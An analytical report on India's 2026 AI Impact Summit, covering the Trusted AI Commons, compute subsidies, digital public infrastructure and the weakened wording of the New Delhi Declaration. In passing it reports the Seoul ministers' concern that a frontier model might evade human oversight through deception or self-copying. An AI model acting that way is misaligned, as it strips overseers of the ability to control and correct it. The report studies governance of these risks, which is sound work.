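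Singh had promised that the group would produce a shared collection of tools and a "global governance framework for AI". IndiaAI's official list of results, *Key Outcomes*, includes the collection as the Framework for the Trusted AI Commons. It includes nothing called a global governance framework, and the nearest title is a Guidance Note on AI Governance.

### The Trusted AI Commons

The Trusted AI Commons is a plan for an open library of tools for checking AI systems. According to CPPR, it would hold evaluation tools, benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems), methods for auditing and for reducing bias, and frameworks for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The library would be federated, meaning that contributors would keep their own resources and the Commons would link them. Any country could use it, but its designers intended it mainly for poorer ones.

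Their starting point was that governments broadly agree on principles for responsible AI but lack the tools, money and institutions to apply them. In CPPR's example, a ministry in Nigeria or Tanzania could use shared benchmarks to check whether an AI system it was about to buy treated people fairly. Shared benchmarks address India's point about governments that cannot test AI themselves.

India agreed to host a small secretariat. An informal steering group would meet twice a year, and volunteers would supply the contents. By February 2026, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the plan, including Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the United Kingdom, but the United States had not. Members have no obligations and face no liability.

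It is doubtful that the Commons works yet. The working group met at IIT Madras in December 2025, two months before the summit, and the programme in *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026* (2025), from the institute's Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), still listed the need for a repository as a discussion topic. At the summit, the OECD and its partners invited developers to submit open-source tools by the end of March. The tools would go into the OECD's own catalogue and help fill the Commons. In the Carnegie India collection, published in April, Tejas Bharadwaj still described the repository as something the group had proposed. By then, the summit's other shared platform, which collects successful uses of AI, already had entries.

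India has also been slow to build the body best placed to support such a library. It announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025 and advertised for a director in May 2026. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, a Hindustan Times opinion piece from 1 October 2026, argued that the country still could not test frontier models for itself. Ayush reported a few days later that the government had not yet formally set up the institute. At the same event, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. If he is right, India has little of its own to contribute to the Commons it hosts.

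A finished Commons could help a country examine a chatbot for a health service, but it would not be enough for testing whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons. That takes specialists and, for the most thorough tests, cooperation from the developer. Partnership on AI called the group's technical tools necessary but also wanted legal and institutional reform. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the IIT Madras centre and led the drafting of India's domestic guidelines, discussed regulation in a June 2026 interview with The Indian Express, *An expert member of the world's first global scientific body on AI*. He feared that countries unable to write strong rules could become "digital colonies", and he thought a globally agreed minimum of regulation, which the Commons does not include, would be useful.

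A smaller initiative may suit the same countries as well. Researchers from India, South Africa and Brazil launched a Global South network on AI safety at the summit, with Singh's backing. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* lists the network's first five projects: multilingual tests, a classification of gender-related harms, guidelines for government purchasing, evaluation methods, and checks on health information systems. Rachel Adams, whose Global Centre on AI Governance is one of the founders, had told Transformer that mainstream AI safety work had not included enough expertise from the Global South. The network's projects concern harms that its members can study now, without inside access to a frontier laboratory.

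### The 2026 International AI Safety Report

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out shortly before the summit. Yoshua Bengio again led the expert panel and presented the findings in New Delhi. According to Brookings, the report reviews what general-purpose AI can do and its emerging risks, including those from agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The experts also discussed capability thresholds, which are preset levels of model ability beyond which a developer promises extra safeguards or a halt.

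Brookings praised the 2026 report for being concrete about model testing, risk reduction and institutional readiness, including in the Global South. It also credited the experts with being open about immature benchmarks and gaps in the evidence. The report therefore already covered some of India's concerns, and a host that wanted to connect capacity with severe risk could have used it.

The United States government declined to back this edition. Its refusal did not change what the scientists wrote, but it meant that the common account of the risks governments had wanted lacked the support of the country that is home to most of the leading developers. The report also had little visible effect on the summit's main text. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, found no reference to frontier AI or its risks in the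 declaration.

### The side events

AI Safety Connect, a Paris-based group that organises discussions between governments, companies and researchers, held three events during the summit. The second took place at the Imperial Hotel, hours after the Indian technology minister announced voluntary company commitments on usage data and testing in more languages. The news agency ANI covered the event in *Industry Leaders Chart Frontier AI Safety Path at Delhi Summit*, based on the organisers' release.

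One panel, with speakers from Google DeepMind, Mastercard and the software company ServiceNow, discussed how firms make safety decisions when they deploy advanced systems. Another, on the differences between national rules, brought together Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the industry body Frontier Model Forum, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute). American officials thus discussed frontier safety with companies at a hotel in the same month that their government declined to back the scientific report.

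Cyrus Hodes, the group's other co-founder, welcomed the new commitments but said they did "not yet address the hard questions", such as how developers assess risk before deployment and how anyone holds them to account. He and Miailhe asked the companies to develop a shared vocabulary for safety, write standards jointly with governments, and return with something definite, such as a pilot or a metric. The release mentions no company agreeing to these requests. Duddilla Sridhar Babu, a minister from the Indian state of Telangana, told the same audience that the Global South was not waiting for others to write safety standards.

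The third event was a panel for policymakers inside the main venue, with the head of the OECD and ministers from Singapore and Malaysia on the programme, so safety got some official attention. Other organisations, including The Future Society and the Centre for Communications Governance, held their own discussions. Brookings found that these discussions kept returning to the technical problem of models outgrowing the tests meant to measure them.

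The two founders also had an argument that fitted India's economic plans. In Business Standard's *AI safety frameworks must keep pace with rapid advances in LLM tools*, published the month after the summit, Miailhe suggested that India could become a testing ground for frontier models, much as it had become a maker of generic drugs. Hodes estimated that safety and security tools could be a $300 billion opportunity for India. That figure is an advocate's guess about a market that barely exists. Vatsa's complaint about benchmarks also shows how much work India would still have to do. But the argument gave the government a reason to care about safety testing that did not depend on fear of catastrophe.

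### What the speakers said about advanced AI

The heads of the leading laboratories spoke on 19 February to a hall that was more than half empty, because the organisers had restricted entry at short notice. Perrigo reported that they mostly talked about India's potential and skilled workforce. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that advanced AI might bring India 25 percent annual economic growth, a number he admitted might "sound absurd".

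Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, also said the world might be "only a couple of years away from early forms of superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that artificial general intelligence, which would match the full range of human abilities, could arrive within five years. A year earlier he had said five to ten. Both men sell this technology and gain from the impression that it will soon become enormously powerful, so their predictions are poor evidence by themselves, but they are also among the few people who see the newest models before release.

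Like India, Altman wanted AI development spread widely, because he feared that advanced AI could otherwise lead to a totalitarian world government. But he also called for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, so that countries could respond quickly as the risks changed. OpenAI had first suggested such a body in 2023. UN Secretary-General António Guterres's warning at the summit was more about power than catastrophe. He said that a few countries or private interests must not decide the future of AI.

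None of this entered the official results. IAPS contrasted the executives' short timelines with the mild declaration, and doubted that a body like the nuclear agency or the existing UN processes could keep up with the technology. The day after Altman spoke, Michael Kratsios, the White House official who led the American delegation, told the summit: "We totally reject global governance of AI." The kind of inspectorate Altman wanted would need access to American companies first, and therefore the consent of the US government.

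## The access programme: digital public infrastructure and shared platforms

India's officials had more to show on access than on safety. India had shared digital systems that hundreds of millions of people use, and a pool of cheap computing. In New Delhi, the working groups added voluntary frameworks and online platforms for other countries.

### How digital public infrastructure works

With digital public infrastructure, a public body sets the rules and looks after the shared core, and others build services on top of it.

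India's digital public infrastructure starts with identity. Residents who enrol in Aadhaar, the national identity scheme, get a 12-digit number linked in a central database to their photograph, fingerprints and iris scans. A bank or ration shop can check a person's identity by submitting the number with a fingerprint or a code sent to the person's phone. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), launched in 2016, moves money directly between bank accounts, even when the two people use different apps. Other systems let people share records such as bank statements with their consent. A new lender can therefore check a customer's identity, read her records and send her money without building any of these systems.

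In December 2025 the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser proposed treating computing power, datasets and AI models in the same way, as Konark Bhandari recounts in the collection by Singh and colleagues. India would first agree on standards for describing data and rules for using it, then link separate data holdings and let users access computing capacity at several sites.

One part of the access programme that already exists is AIKosh, a government platform for sharing AI resources. It held 7,541 datasets and 273 models in February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau. By December 2025 it had 11,000 registered users, who had made 26,000 downloads, an average of about 2.4 each.

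AI services are only partly comparable to identity and payment systems. An identity check has a right answer and costs almost nothing to repeat, whereas a language model gives answers of uneven quality, needs expensive chips for every use, and may be out of date within a year. Even after a government has published the standards for an AI service, somebody has to keep paying to run it.

### One phone call, step by step

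Suppose a cotton farmer in Maharashtra rings a voice service and asks in Marathi what to do about bollworm on her crop and whether her latest instalment has arrived from PM-KISAN, a federal scheme that pays landholding farmers 6,000 rupees a year. The parts of such a service exist in India.

The service records the caller's voice, and a speech-recognition model turns the recording into Marathi text. The caller pays for the call unless the operator provides a free number. To build a good model, a developer needs many hours of speech from people who talk like the caller. The government pays for some of this speech data through Bhashini, its language-technology platform. The developer trains the model on rented GPUs, and the government can pay part of the rent.

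The service can answer her question about the money without further AI. It sends a code to her phone to confirm her identity, then looks up the payment in the scheme's records. An ordinary server can do this in a moment, and the ministry that runs the scheme pays for it. A careful designer would keep the language model out of this step because it might invent a date.

To answer the farmer's question about bollworm, a language model searches approved farming guidance, picks out what applies to her crop and district, and writes a short answer. Another model reads it aloud in Marathi. The operator can run Indian models on GPUs from the government's pool, at about 65 rupees (70 US cents) an hour each. Assuming, for illustration, that one GPU handles 500 questions an hour, the computing costs 0.13 rupees a question. The operator can also send the question to a foreign company's model and pay for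 each use. Either way, a government department or start-up pays instead of the farmer.

If she then buys insect traps, she can pay the shop through UPI. An ordinary UPI payment is free for her and the shop, so banks and payment firms bear the cost, and the government reimburses part of it.

On these assumptions, computing costs less per call than recording rural speech, keeping the guidance current, checking the answers and employing someone the farmer can reach when the advice is wrong.

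### Exclusion and privacy

The identity check has the longest record of harm. A fingerprint reader may fail to recognise a labourer whose skin has worn smooth, or the connection may drop, and someone entitled to food goes home without it.

The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested the effect of requiring a fingerprint or similar check to collect subsidised food in Jharkhand, in an experiment published in 2020 that covered about 15 million people entitled to the food. The requirement did not by itself reduce the amount that went missing from the programme, and people who had not registered an Aadhaar number beforehand received about 10 percent less food. When the state later used the transaction records to decide how much grain to send out, losses fell sharply, but genuine claimants also received less.

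The government defends Aadhaar by arguing that it saves public money by removing duplicate and fictitious claimants. Losses did fall in the later stage in Jharkhand, which partly supports this claim. The authority that runs Aadhaar has also told agencies to use other methods when a fingerprint fails, but that helps only if the shopkeeper knows the rule and has a reason to follow it. An AI voice service could add new errors, such as a misheard name or district.

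Using a person's Aadhaar number in many databases raises a privacy concern because it makes their records easier to combine. In 2018 India's Supreme Court allowed the government to require Aadhaar for welfare but struck down a provision that let private companies demand it. Parliament passed a data protection law in 2023 that allows the central government to exempt public agencies.

The summit's expert group on data recommended punishing actual harms instead of limiting the supply of data, according to *From Dialogue to Deployment* (Kulkarni, 2026), a favourable account in a weekly close to India's ruling party. This would help a developer who needs recordings of Marathi speakers, but it would do less for a farmer whose records leaked, because she would have to discover the leak and prove that it had hurt her.

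A commentary in Deccan Herald argued that India should extend social audits to AI. Communities already hold these audits under the rural right to work, checking official records in public, and the Right to Information Act lets citizens scrutinise what the state does. Social audits would suit AI welfare systems well, since people the system wrongly rejected could come to the meeting and say so.

### The subsidised computing scheme

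The IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, has a budget of 103.72 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion). Under its computing scheme, private providers register GPUs in their own data centres, and approved users book them through a portal at a reduced price. The scheme has 14 providers, with sites in Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru and other cities, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*.

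The government first aimed for 10,000 GPUs, according to Business Standard. In March 2026, junior technology minister Jitin Prasada told parliament that the pool had reached 38,231, as NewKerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) reported. Of the IndiaAI Mission's 190 approved projects, 78 were with government bodies and 46 with start-ups and small firms.

Users pay much less for computing than they would on the world market. In Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, put the average cost at 115.85 rupees an hour, compared with $2.50 to $3 globally. The standard 40 percent subsidy lowers that to about 70 rupees, close to the 65 that the government now quotes.

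What the developers of India's own large models pay is less clear. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* cites an unnamed source who said that the state covers all their computing costs, while other uses get a 40 percent subsidy. That does not match the terms for the first four start-ups, which covered at most a quarter of their computing costs.

The number of GPUs in the pool is also a poor guide to how many are in use. When the total was about 34,000, the mission had paid 111.85 crore rupees (roughly $12 million) in subsidies. At a subsidy of 40 percent of the average price, that would cover about 24 million GPU-hours, or one month of full use of the whole pool. This estimate is rough because subsidy payments may lag behind use, but it suggests that the government was counting capacity well before researchers and firms had fully used it.

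At the summit the government promised 20,000 more GPUs, and Singh and colleagues report a target of 100,000 by the end of 2026. In October the Digital India website still gave the total as more than 38,000. Unless that figure is badly out of date, the government will miss its target by a wide margin.

Officials present the scheme as an answer to corporate power. The Press Information Bureau contrasts it with countries where a few corporations hold advanced infrastructure and so shape who gets to innovate. But the statement on the Digital India site acknowledges that GPUs are made mainly in one country. ORF America's *Impact, Development, and Deployment* suggested that the United States could help by recertifying older GPUs for export to India.

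### What other countries received

The computing pool serves Indian start-ups and universities, so a clinic in Malawi or a university in Nepal cannot book time on it through this scheme. Besides the Trusted AI Commons for safety tools, the New Delhi summit gave other governments a group of voluntary frameworks and networks.

| Output | What it offers | Support at the summit | What existed |
|---|---|---|---|
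| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | A framework for access to computing, data and models | 22 to 25 countries and organisations, depending on the count | A published text |
| Global AI Impact Commons | A website of AI projects already in use | Open to any country | More than 80 entries from over 30 countries |
| Network of AI for Science Institutions | An online network linking research bodies | 19 partner countries | A launch and a list of aims |
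| Principles and playbook on skills | Guidance on training and retraining workers | 24 countries and organisations for the principles | Published texts |
| Principles and playbook on efficient AI | Guidance on saving energy and water | 22 countries for the principles | Published texts and a challenge run with UNESCO and France |

The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs includes no funding for any of these, and each depends on what its members or host choose to spend.

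The Charter rests on the idea of diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. The Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) welcomed this focus, arguing that the long-term economic gains from a general-purpose technology come more from wide use than from cutting-edge research. Harvard's Ash Center observed that governments invoke diffusion eagerly but struggle to define it. It could mean the number of people with an AI tool, the number of local firms building on AI, or the share of the economy that uses it. These measures call for different policies. For example, free chatbots for students would immediately raise the first but might not raise the second. Because the Charter is non-binding, an endorsing government can choose whichever meaning suits it.

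Each entry in the Global AI Impact Commons follows a standard format that covers the project's results, its partners, and the money, staff and technology it needed. In the Carnegie India collection, Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh give the example of Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms. According to its entry, the tool suits several African countries, where courts are now piloting it, because it needs modest resources and those countries share a history of common law with India. A ministry considering such a tool could learn a good deal from the entry before spending anything.

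Mittal and Singh argue that the site needs a permanent institution and stable funding to check new entries and update old ones, or it will become an unreliable archive. They also want it to include failures, which seems more important, because a ministry cannot learn from successes alone how often similar projects failed.

India, Singapore and Canada led the work on science. *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (Singapore Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2026) describes a virtual network through which institutions share methods, pool resources and look for research partners. The network also aims to provide "funding linkages", which would help members find money elsewhere. The ministry's factsheet lists no projects or budget. The Arunachal Times (2026) reports 19 initial partner countries. IDRC, Canada's public funder of development research,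 supported Canada's role in the working group, but this does not necessarily mean that it funds the network.

Governments produced guidance on skills, and companies offered the training. Kulkarni lists plans by Google to train 20 million public servants and to bring generative AI to more than 10,000 school laboratories, which would reach 11 million students. Few education ministries could pay for help on this scale, but it also gives a supplier influence over which tools officials and children learn to use.

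### Three meanings of AI sovereignty

Many governments at the summit also said they wanted AI sovereignty, or control over the AI their countries depend on. India, France and the United States used the term to mean different things.

Indian officials mostly use "access" to mean domestic capacity: GPUs in Indian data centres, data under Indian law, and models that work in Indian languages. The government chose 12 teams from more than 500 proposals to build these models. Four of them, including Sarvam AI and BharatGen, launched models at the summit. Construction World reports that these sometimes beat frontier models on regional benchmarks, especially at understanding documents. This is useful for services that farmers use by phone, but it does not show that the models match frontier AI in general.

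France has wanted European companies, such as the Paris model developer Mistral, to be able to compete with American and Chinese ones. The Ash Center regards sovereignty as the focus of the Paris summit and diffusion as the focus of the New Delhi summit. French sovereignty relies on foreign money, since a large part of the €109 billion in investment that Macron announced came from investors in the United Arab Emirates and Canada.

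The American meaning of AI sovereignty is close to owning a good product. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, argued in New Delhi that no country could realistically be completely self-sufficient in AI, but that a country could adopt the best technology quickly and keep its autonomy. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying, "America wants to help."

The help comes through the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up in July 2025. Groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips and data centres, data systems, models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health and farming. Federal agencies can support the packages with loans, guarantees and other finance. A government could get a working system much faster this way than by training its own models.

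The three versions of sovereignty can be compared by what a country would keep if a foreign supplier withdrew. A country that bought an American package would still have its machines, but it would lose updates, replacement chips and perhaps the models. India would keep Sarvam's models and its own datasets but would struggle to replace the GPUs. France would be in a similar position. None of the three amounts to independence in the ordinary sense, and Indian officials sometimes use the word "sovereign" loosely. Kulkarni applies it to a data centre planned by the engineering group Larsen & Toubro, though the project is a venture with Nvidia, an American chip company.

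India has continued to make deals with foreign suppliers. During the summit Google DeepMind (2026) announced a partnership with Indian government bodies to widen access to its frontier models, having made similar arrangements with the United States and Britain. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains whose members include Japan, South Korea and Israel. Fortune describes the alliance's purpose as countering Chinese AI efforts, which fits poorly with India's role as a go-between. Kulkarni sees membership as a way for India to shape the rules. Bhandari calls it a good start towards the bargaining power he wants India to have.

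The AI Now Institute, with two partner organisations, published essays on ideas, including sovereignty, that it thought such summits could dilute or co-opt. The objection has some force, because a state can control its computing while its citizens have no control over how the state uses it, as when people were wrongly cut off from rations.

### The investment pledges and their costs

Most of the money the summit attracted was for data centres. Reliance and Adani alone pledged more than $200 billion, the total usually reported for the summit. EnterpriseAM reports $250 billion for infrastructure and $20 billion for start-ups in advanced technology. Foreign pledges were smaller. Google's $15 billion centre in Visakhapatnam, first announced the previous October, was among the largest, and two American venture capital firms, Lightspeed and General Catalyst, promised $10 billion and $5 billion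 respectively.

The government's budget of 1 February had already given foreign companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they used Indian data centres to provide global cloud services, as the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore noted. Building data centres in India costs about $7 per watt of capacity, among the lowest costs in the world, and many state governments add cheap land and electricity. The policy is only loosely connected to access for the poor. A company could qualify for the tax holiday by serving customers in Europe, and the farmer's service would need a tiny fraction of the new capacity.

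Adarsh Ranjan, in the Carnegie India collection, reports that India's data centre capacity grew from 375 megawatts in 2020 to about 1,500 in 2025, and that forecasters expect 9,000 by 2030. The centres' share of national electricity use would rise from under 1 percent to about 3 percent. The grid already loses more than 16 percent of its power in transmission and distribution. It would need new high-voltage substations, and ordinary customers could pay for them through higher bills. Where the grid fails, operators use diesel generators.

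Water is the harder problem for the cities that hold most of the centres, including Chennai. Ranjan estimates that a data centre uses 25.5 million litres a year for each megawatt, and that all of India's centres together used about 150 billion litres in 2025, rising to 358 billion by 2030. These estimates do not match, since at the first rate 1,500 megawatts would need only about 38 billion litres. The larger figure may include water used to generate the centres' electricity, some of which would be drawn elsewhere. A government planning for Chennai would need to know which estimate applies.

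The government's Economic Survey for 2026 warned that rapid growth in AI data centres could put severe stress on the grid and on groundwater. Adani has promised to run its centres on renewable power. But the technology ministry's 2023 guidelines on efficient data centres are advisory, and state policies reward sustainable practice but do not require it. The ministry discussed a new national policy with industry in August 2025 without publishing the draft.

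At the summit, India endorsed the principles on efficient AI, which favour measuring how much energy and water AI systems use. Ranjan wants the government to write such conditions into policy now, while companies are still deciding where and how to build.

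## The New Delhi Declaration: wording, signatories and the price of agreement

The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, the summit's main political text, mentions all the platforms and principles the working groups produced. It is short, with a preamble, a section for each of the seven chakras and a conclusion. In each section, the governments say in a sentence or two why the subject matters, then acknowledge what the working group produced.

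More governments backed the New Delhi Declaration than any earlier declaration in the summit series. The United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, also backed it. The declaration does not contain the word "risk".

### What the verbs commit a government to

Summit declarations are not binding, so their choice of verbs matters. In the version that India's Ministry of External Affairs published, governments "take note of" seven things, including the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI and the Global AI Impact Commons. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that this phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The AI summits are outside the UN and need not follow its usage, but many of the same foreign ministries negotiate both kinds of text. Governments that took note of the Charter were acknowledging that it exists, and supporting it was a separate step, which no more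 than 25 countries and organisations had taken at the summit.

The endorsers also "recognize" some points, a slightly stronger verb because it means accepting that something is true or that it matters. For example, they recognised that better access to research infrastructure can help scientists use AI, but a government can accept that without acting on it.

The declaration comes closest to a promise on a particular subject when it turns to energy, where the endorsers accepted that the principles on efficient AI "would guide us" in developing such systems. Apart from that, they undertook to work on a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity and said they remained committed to their shared aspirations. It would be hard to show that a government had broken either undertaking. The signatories at Bletchley, by contrast, used the verb "resolve" four times, including for their plan to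 cooperate on frontier risk.

The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, attached to nearly every framework, network and set of principles on the list. It is almost redundant, since endorsing a declaration creates no legal duty. The repetition seems meant to reassure governments that feared a voluntary platform might later become an obligation.

### From "safe" to "secure"

The declaration covers the work of the Safe and Trusted AI group under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", and its preamble refers to the same subject as the "trustworthiness of AI systems".

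"Safe" and "secure" overlap in meaning but are not synonyms. Safety usually concerns the harm an AI system may do, whether through misuse, malfunction or behaviour its developers did not intend. Security usually concerns protecting a system, or a country, against hostile people. A model that helps someone make a pathogen is both a safety and a security problem. A model that evades its operators' control is clearly a safety problem, but "security" describes it only awkwardly.

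The New Delhi passage does not list the dangers that "security" covers. This omission matters more than the change of word, which does not by itself prove that governments had stopped addressing severe risks. Britain's AI Security Institute kept testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities after it dropped "safety" from its name in 2025.

In the 2023 Bletchley declaration, published by the UK government, the signatories affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of ways to address them, was "especially urgent". In New Delhi the endorsers noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The New Delhi drafters may have worked from the Bletchley sentence, though "deepening our understanding" is also a stock expression. The later sentence has "security aspects" instead of "risks" and "important" instead of "especially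 urgent", and it doesn't mention addressing the risks. It is also unclear what the "security aspects" refer to.

In the rest of the sentence, the endorsers recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. The phrase about industry doesn't commit companies to anything or governments to checking what companies do, and it lets companies choose the measures. It does imply that a government endorsing the text regards such measures as a proper part of AI policy, which is useful to a company arguing against legislation.

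If a government later wanted to require independent tests of frontier models before release, its officials could cite the words about appropriate policy frameworks and the public interest, and add that the passage covers the whole lifecycle of AI, including development. A developer that objected could cite "industry-led voluntary measures" and "enable innovation". Both would be quoting accurately, so the passage would not settle the dispute. That is probably one reason so many governments could accept it.

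Journalists tended to describe the declaration in terms it does not use. AFP's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), published in Free Malaysia Today, described the text as cautious about dangers ranging from misinformation and surveillance to devastating new pathogens, none of which it mentions. MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026), a summary for regulatory specialists, described the countries as ensuring that AI was "safe and trustworthy". Fortune called the principles "inclusive" and "human-centric", words that are also absent from the declaration.

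### Four summits compared

The table below shows how often four words appear in the main texts of the four summits. Seoul has two rows because leaders and ministers agreed separate documents. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reproduces both. The counts include headings within the text and forms such as "risk-based", but not "safeguard".

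| Text | Who agreed to it | "safe", "safety" | "risk" | "frontier" | "voluntary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU at the time | 15 | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 12 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | 26 | 22 | 13 | 0 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
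| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency, by May 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

These counts can mislead because the documents differ in length, and one of the 26 uses in the Seoul ministers' statement is in the phrase "social safety nets". But the length of the New Delhi text does not explain its three zero counts, which a search of the full version confirms.

The sharpest fall came between Seoul and Paris. The word "frontier" had already disappeared by the time India took over, and "risk" appeared only once in the Paris text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, in reference to the integrity of information. The Paris signatories still commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The New Delhi endorsers mentioned no earlier summit, so a newcomer reading only their declaration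 could not tell that the series had started with frontier AI.

The Seoul ministers gave the fullest account of severe risk in any of these texts. They recognised that a frontier model might help non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons, and that one might evade human oversight through deception or by copying and adapting itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

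India signed that statement, as did Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the Philippines, so interest in the subject was not limited to rich countries. China and Brazil, which had both signed at Bletchley, did not sign it. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the proposals. Strong wording had therefore already failed once to produce the next step, which matters when judging how much governments gave up by using weak wording in New Delhi.

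### The development agenda also lost words

The declaration has little on safety. Most of its seven sections concern subjects relevant to poorer countries, namely access, skills, science or growth, but the text contains neither "Global South" nor "developing countries". It does not mention the digital divide or the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. India's signature phrase, "digital public infrastructure", appears only as "robust digital infrastructure". The working group on Inclusion for Social Empowerment became a section on "Access for Social Empowerment", and the word "inclusion" does not appear in the text.

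The Bletchley signatories named developing countries and the digital divide, although development was a minor theme for them. In Paris the signatories described assisting developing countries as urgent and listed avoiding market concentration among their priorities. In New Delhi the endorsers recognised the importance of making AI resources more affordable and accessible for "all countries", which includes rich countries such as Germany and the United States.

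The declaration also doesn't mention privacy, bias, gender equality or human rights, although the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts all mention human rights. Safety researchers and civil society groups, who had disagreed about what the summits should cover, therefore both lost the wording they cared about.

*From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), by DFRLab, a research centre at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, found large gaps in the outcome and linked them to a fragmented field in which parallel initiatives develop in isolation. The criticism fits the preamble, which refers only to complementing "existing international and other initiatives". The Paris signatories had named the UN resolutions, the African Union's AI strategy, the OECD, the G7 and the G20, and had reaffirmed their support for the UN's planned scientific panel and global dialogue. *Leading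 Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), by the South Centre, a think tank run jointly by developing countries, notes that the G7, the G20, the BRICS group of large emerging economies, UN agencies and others have all convened meetings on AI governance. The New Delhi text does not explain how a government's endorsement relates to any of these initiatives.

### The drafts

The European Union left the best record of how the text came about, because the European Commission needs member states' approval before it can endorse a document on their behalf. According to a register entry for the Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), the Commission gave notice on 15 January 2026 that it intended to join talks on a declaration. Member states' telecommunications officials were due to consider this on 22 January.

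On 10 February those officials received a draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), under restricted distribution. It almost exactly matches the text India published eleven days later. The two differ only in a spelling, a comma, two errors of grammar ("complimentarily" for "complementarity", "to fostering" for "to foster") and the list of endorsers. The draft already contained every sentence on security, voluntary measures and the platforms. It had no square brackets, which usually mark unsettled passages, and its only gaps were for the number of countries and their names.

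The Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), a note to delegations from three days later, has the same text, including the errors. Ambassadors were to approve this version on 18 February as a "non-binding instrument". Governments had therefore settled the wording at least nine days before their leaders met on 19 February. Much the same had happened in Paris, where the Council's copy was also dated before the summit.

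The talks in the last few days were about signatures. On Friday 20 February, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said there was "huge consensus" but declined to give details of the text, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). He said more than 70 countries had signed, adding, "We are just trying to maximize the number." In Deccan Herald's *All major countries signed India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026), he compared this with about 60 signatories in Paris, expected the total to pass 80, and said many foreign ministers were still discussing the document. Publication slipped from Friday to Saturday for the same reason. In the meantime, TIME reported that few details of the text were available beyond one sentence from an EU press release.

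The text did not change after 10 February, so concessions in the last week do not explain its weak language. Governments may still have asked for changes and been refused, and a few may have stayed away for that reason.

The more important bargaining, if there was any, happened earlier. The Council's secretariat called the draft of 10 February "revised", so at least one older version existed, but it does not appear to be public. Without it, nobody outside the negotiations can say whether India's first draft included "safe", "risk" or "inclusion", or which government wanted them out. India may have removed them at the request of the United States, or, knowing Washington's objections to the Paris text, may never have put them in.

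### Who endorsed it

Reported totals of endorsers differ because they were given at different times and some include organisations as well as countries. On 21 February, before the declaration was released, government sources put the total at 80 countries, including the United States and Britain, according to Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by US, 79 other countries* (2026). That evening *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from India's public radio service, News On AIR, reported the official total of 88 countries and organisations. AFP's figure of 86 countries is consistent with this, because the 88 included the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances small farmers.

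Bangladesh brought the number of signatories to 89, as listed in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Costa Rica and Guatemala brought it to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Colombia followed, and by the end of May the foreign ministry's list had 92 entries, 90 of them countries.

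Of the 58 countries that signed in Paris, 51 also endorsed the New Delhi text. Another 39 countries that had not signed in Paris endorsed it, among them the United States, Britain, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Ethiopia, Bangladesh and the Philippines, and small states such as Bhutan, Fiji and Suriname. The number of African countries rose from seven to twelve. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the text, as did Iran and Israel.

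Twenty-six of the 28 countries that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm at Bletchley in 2023 endorsed the 2026 New Delhi Declaration, which does not contain the word "risk". Nigeria and Türkiye did not endorse it.

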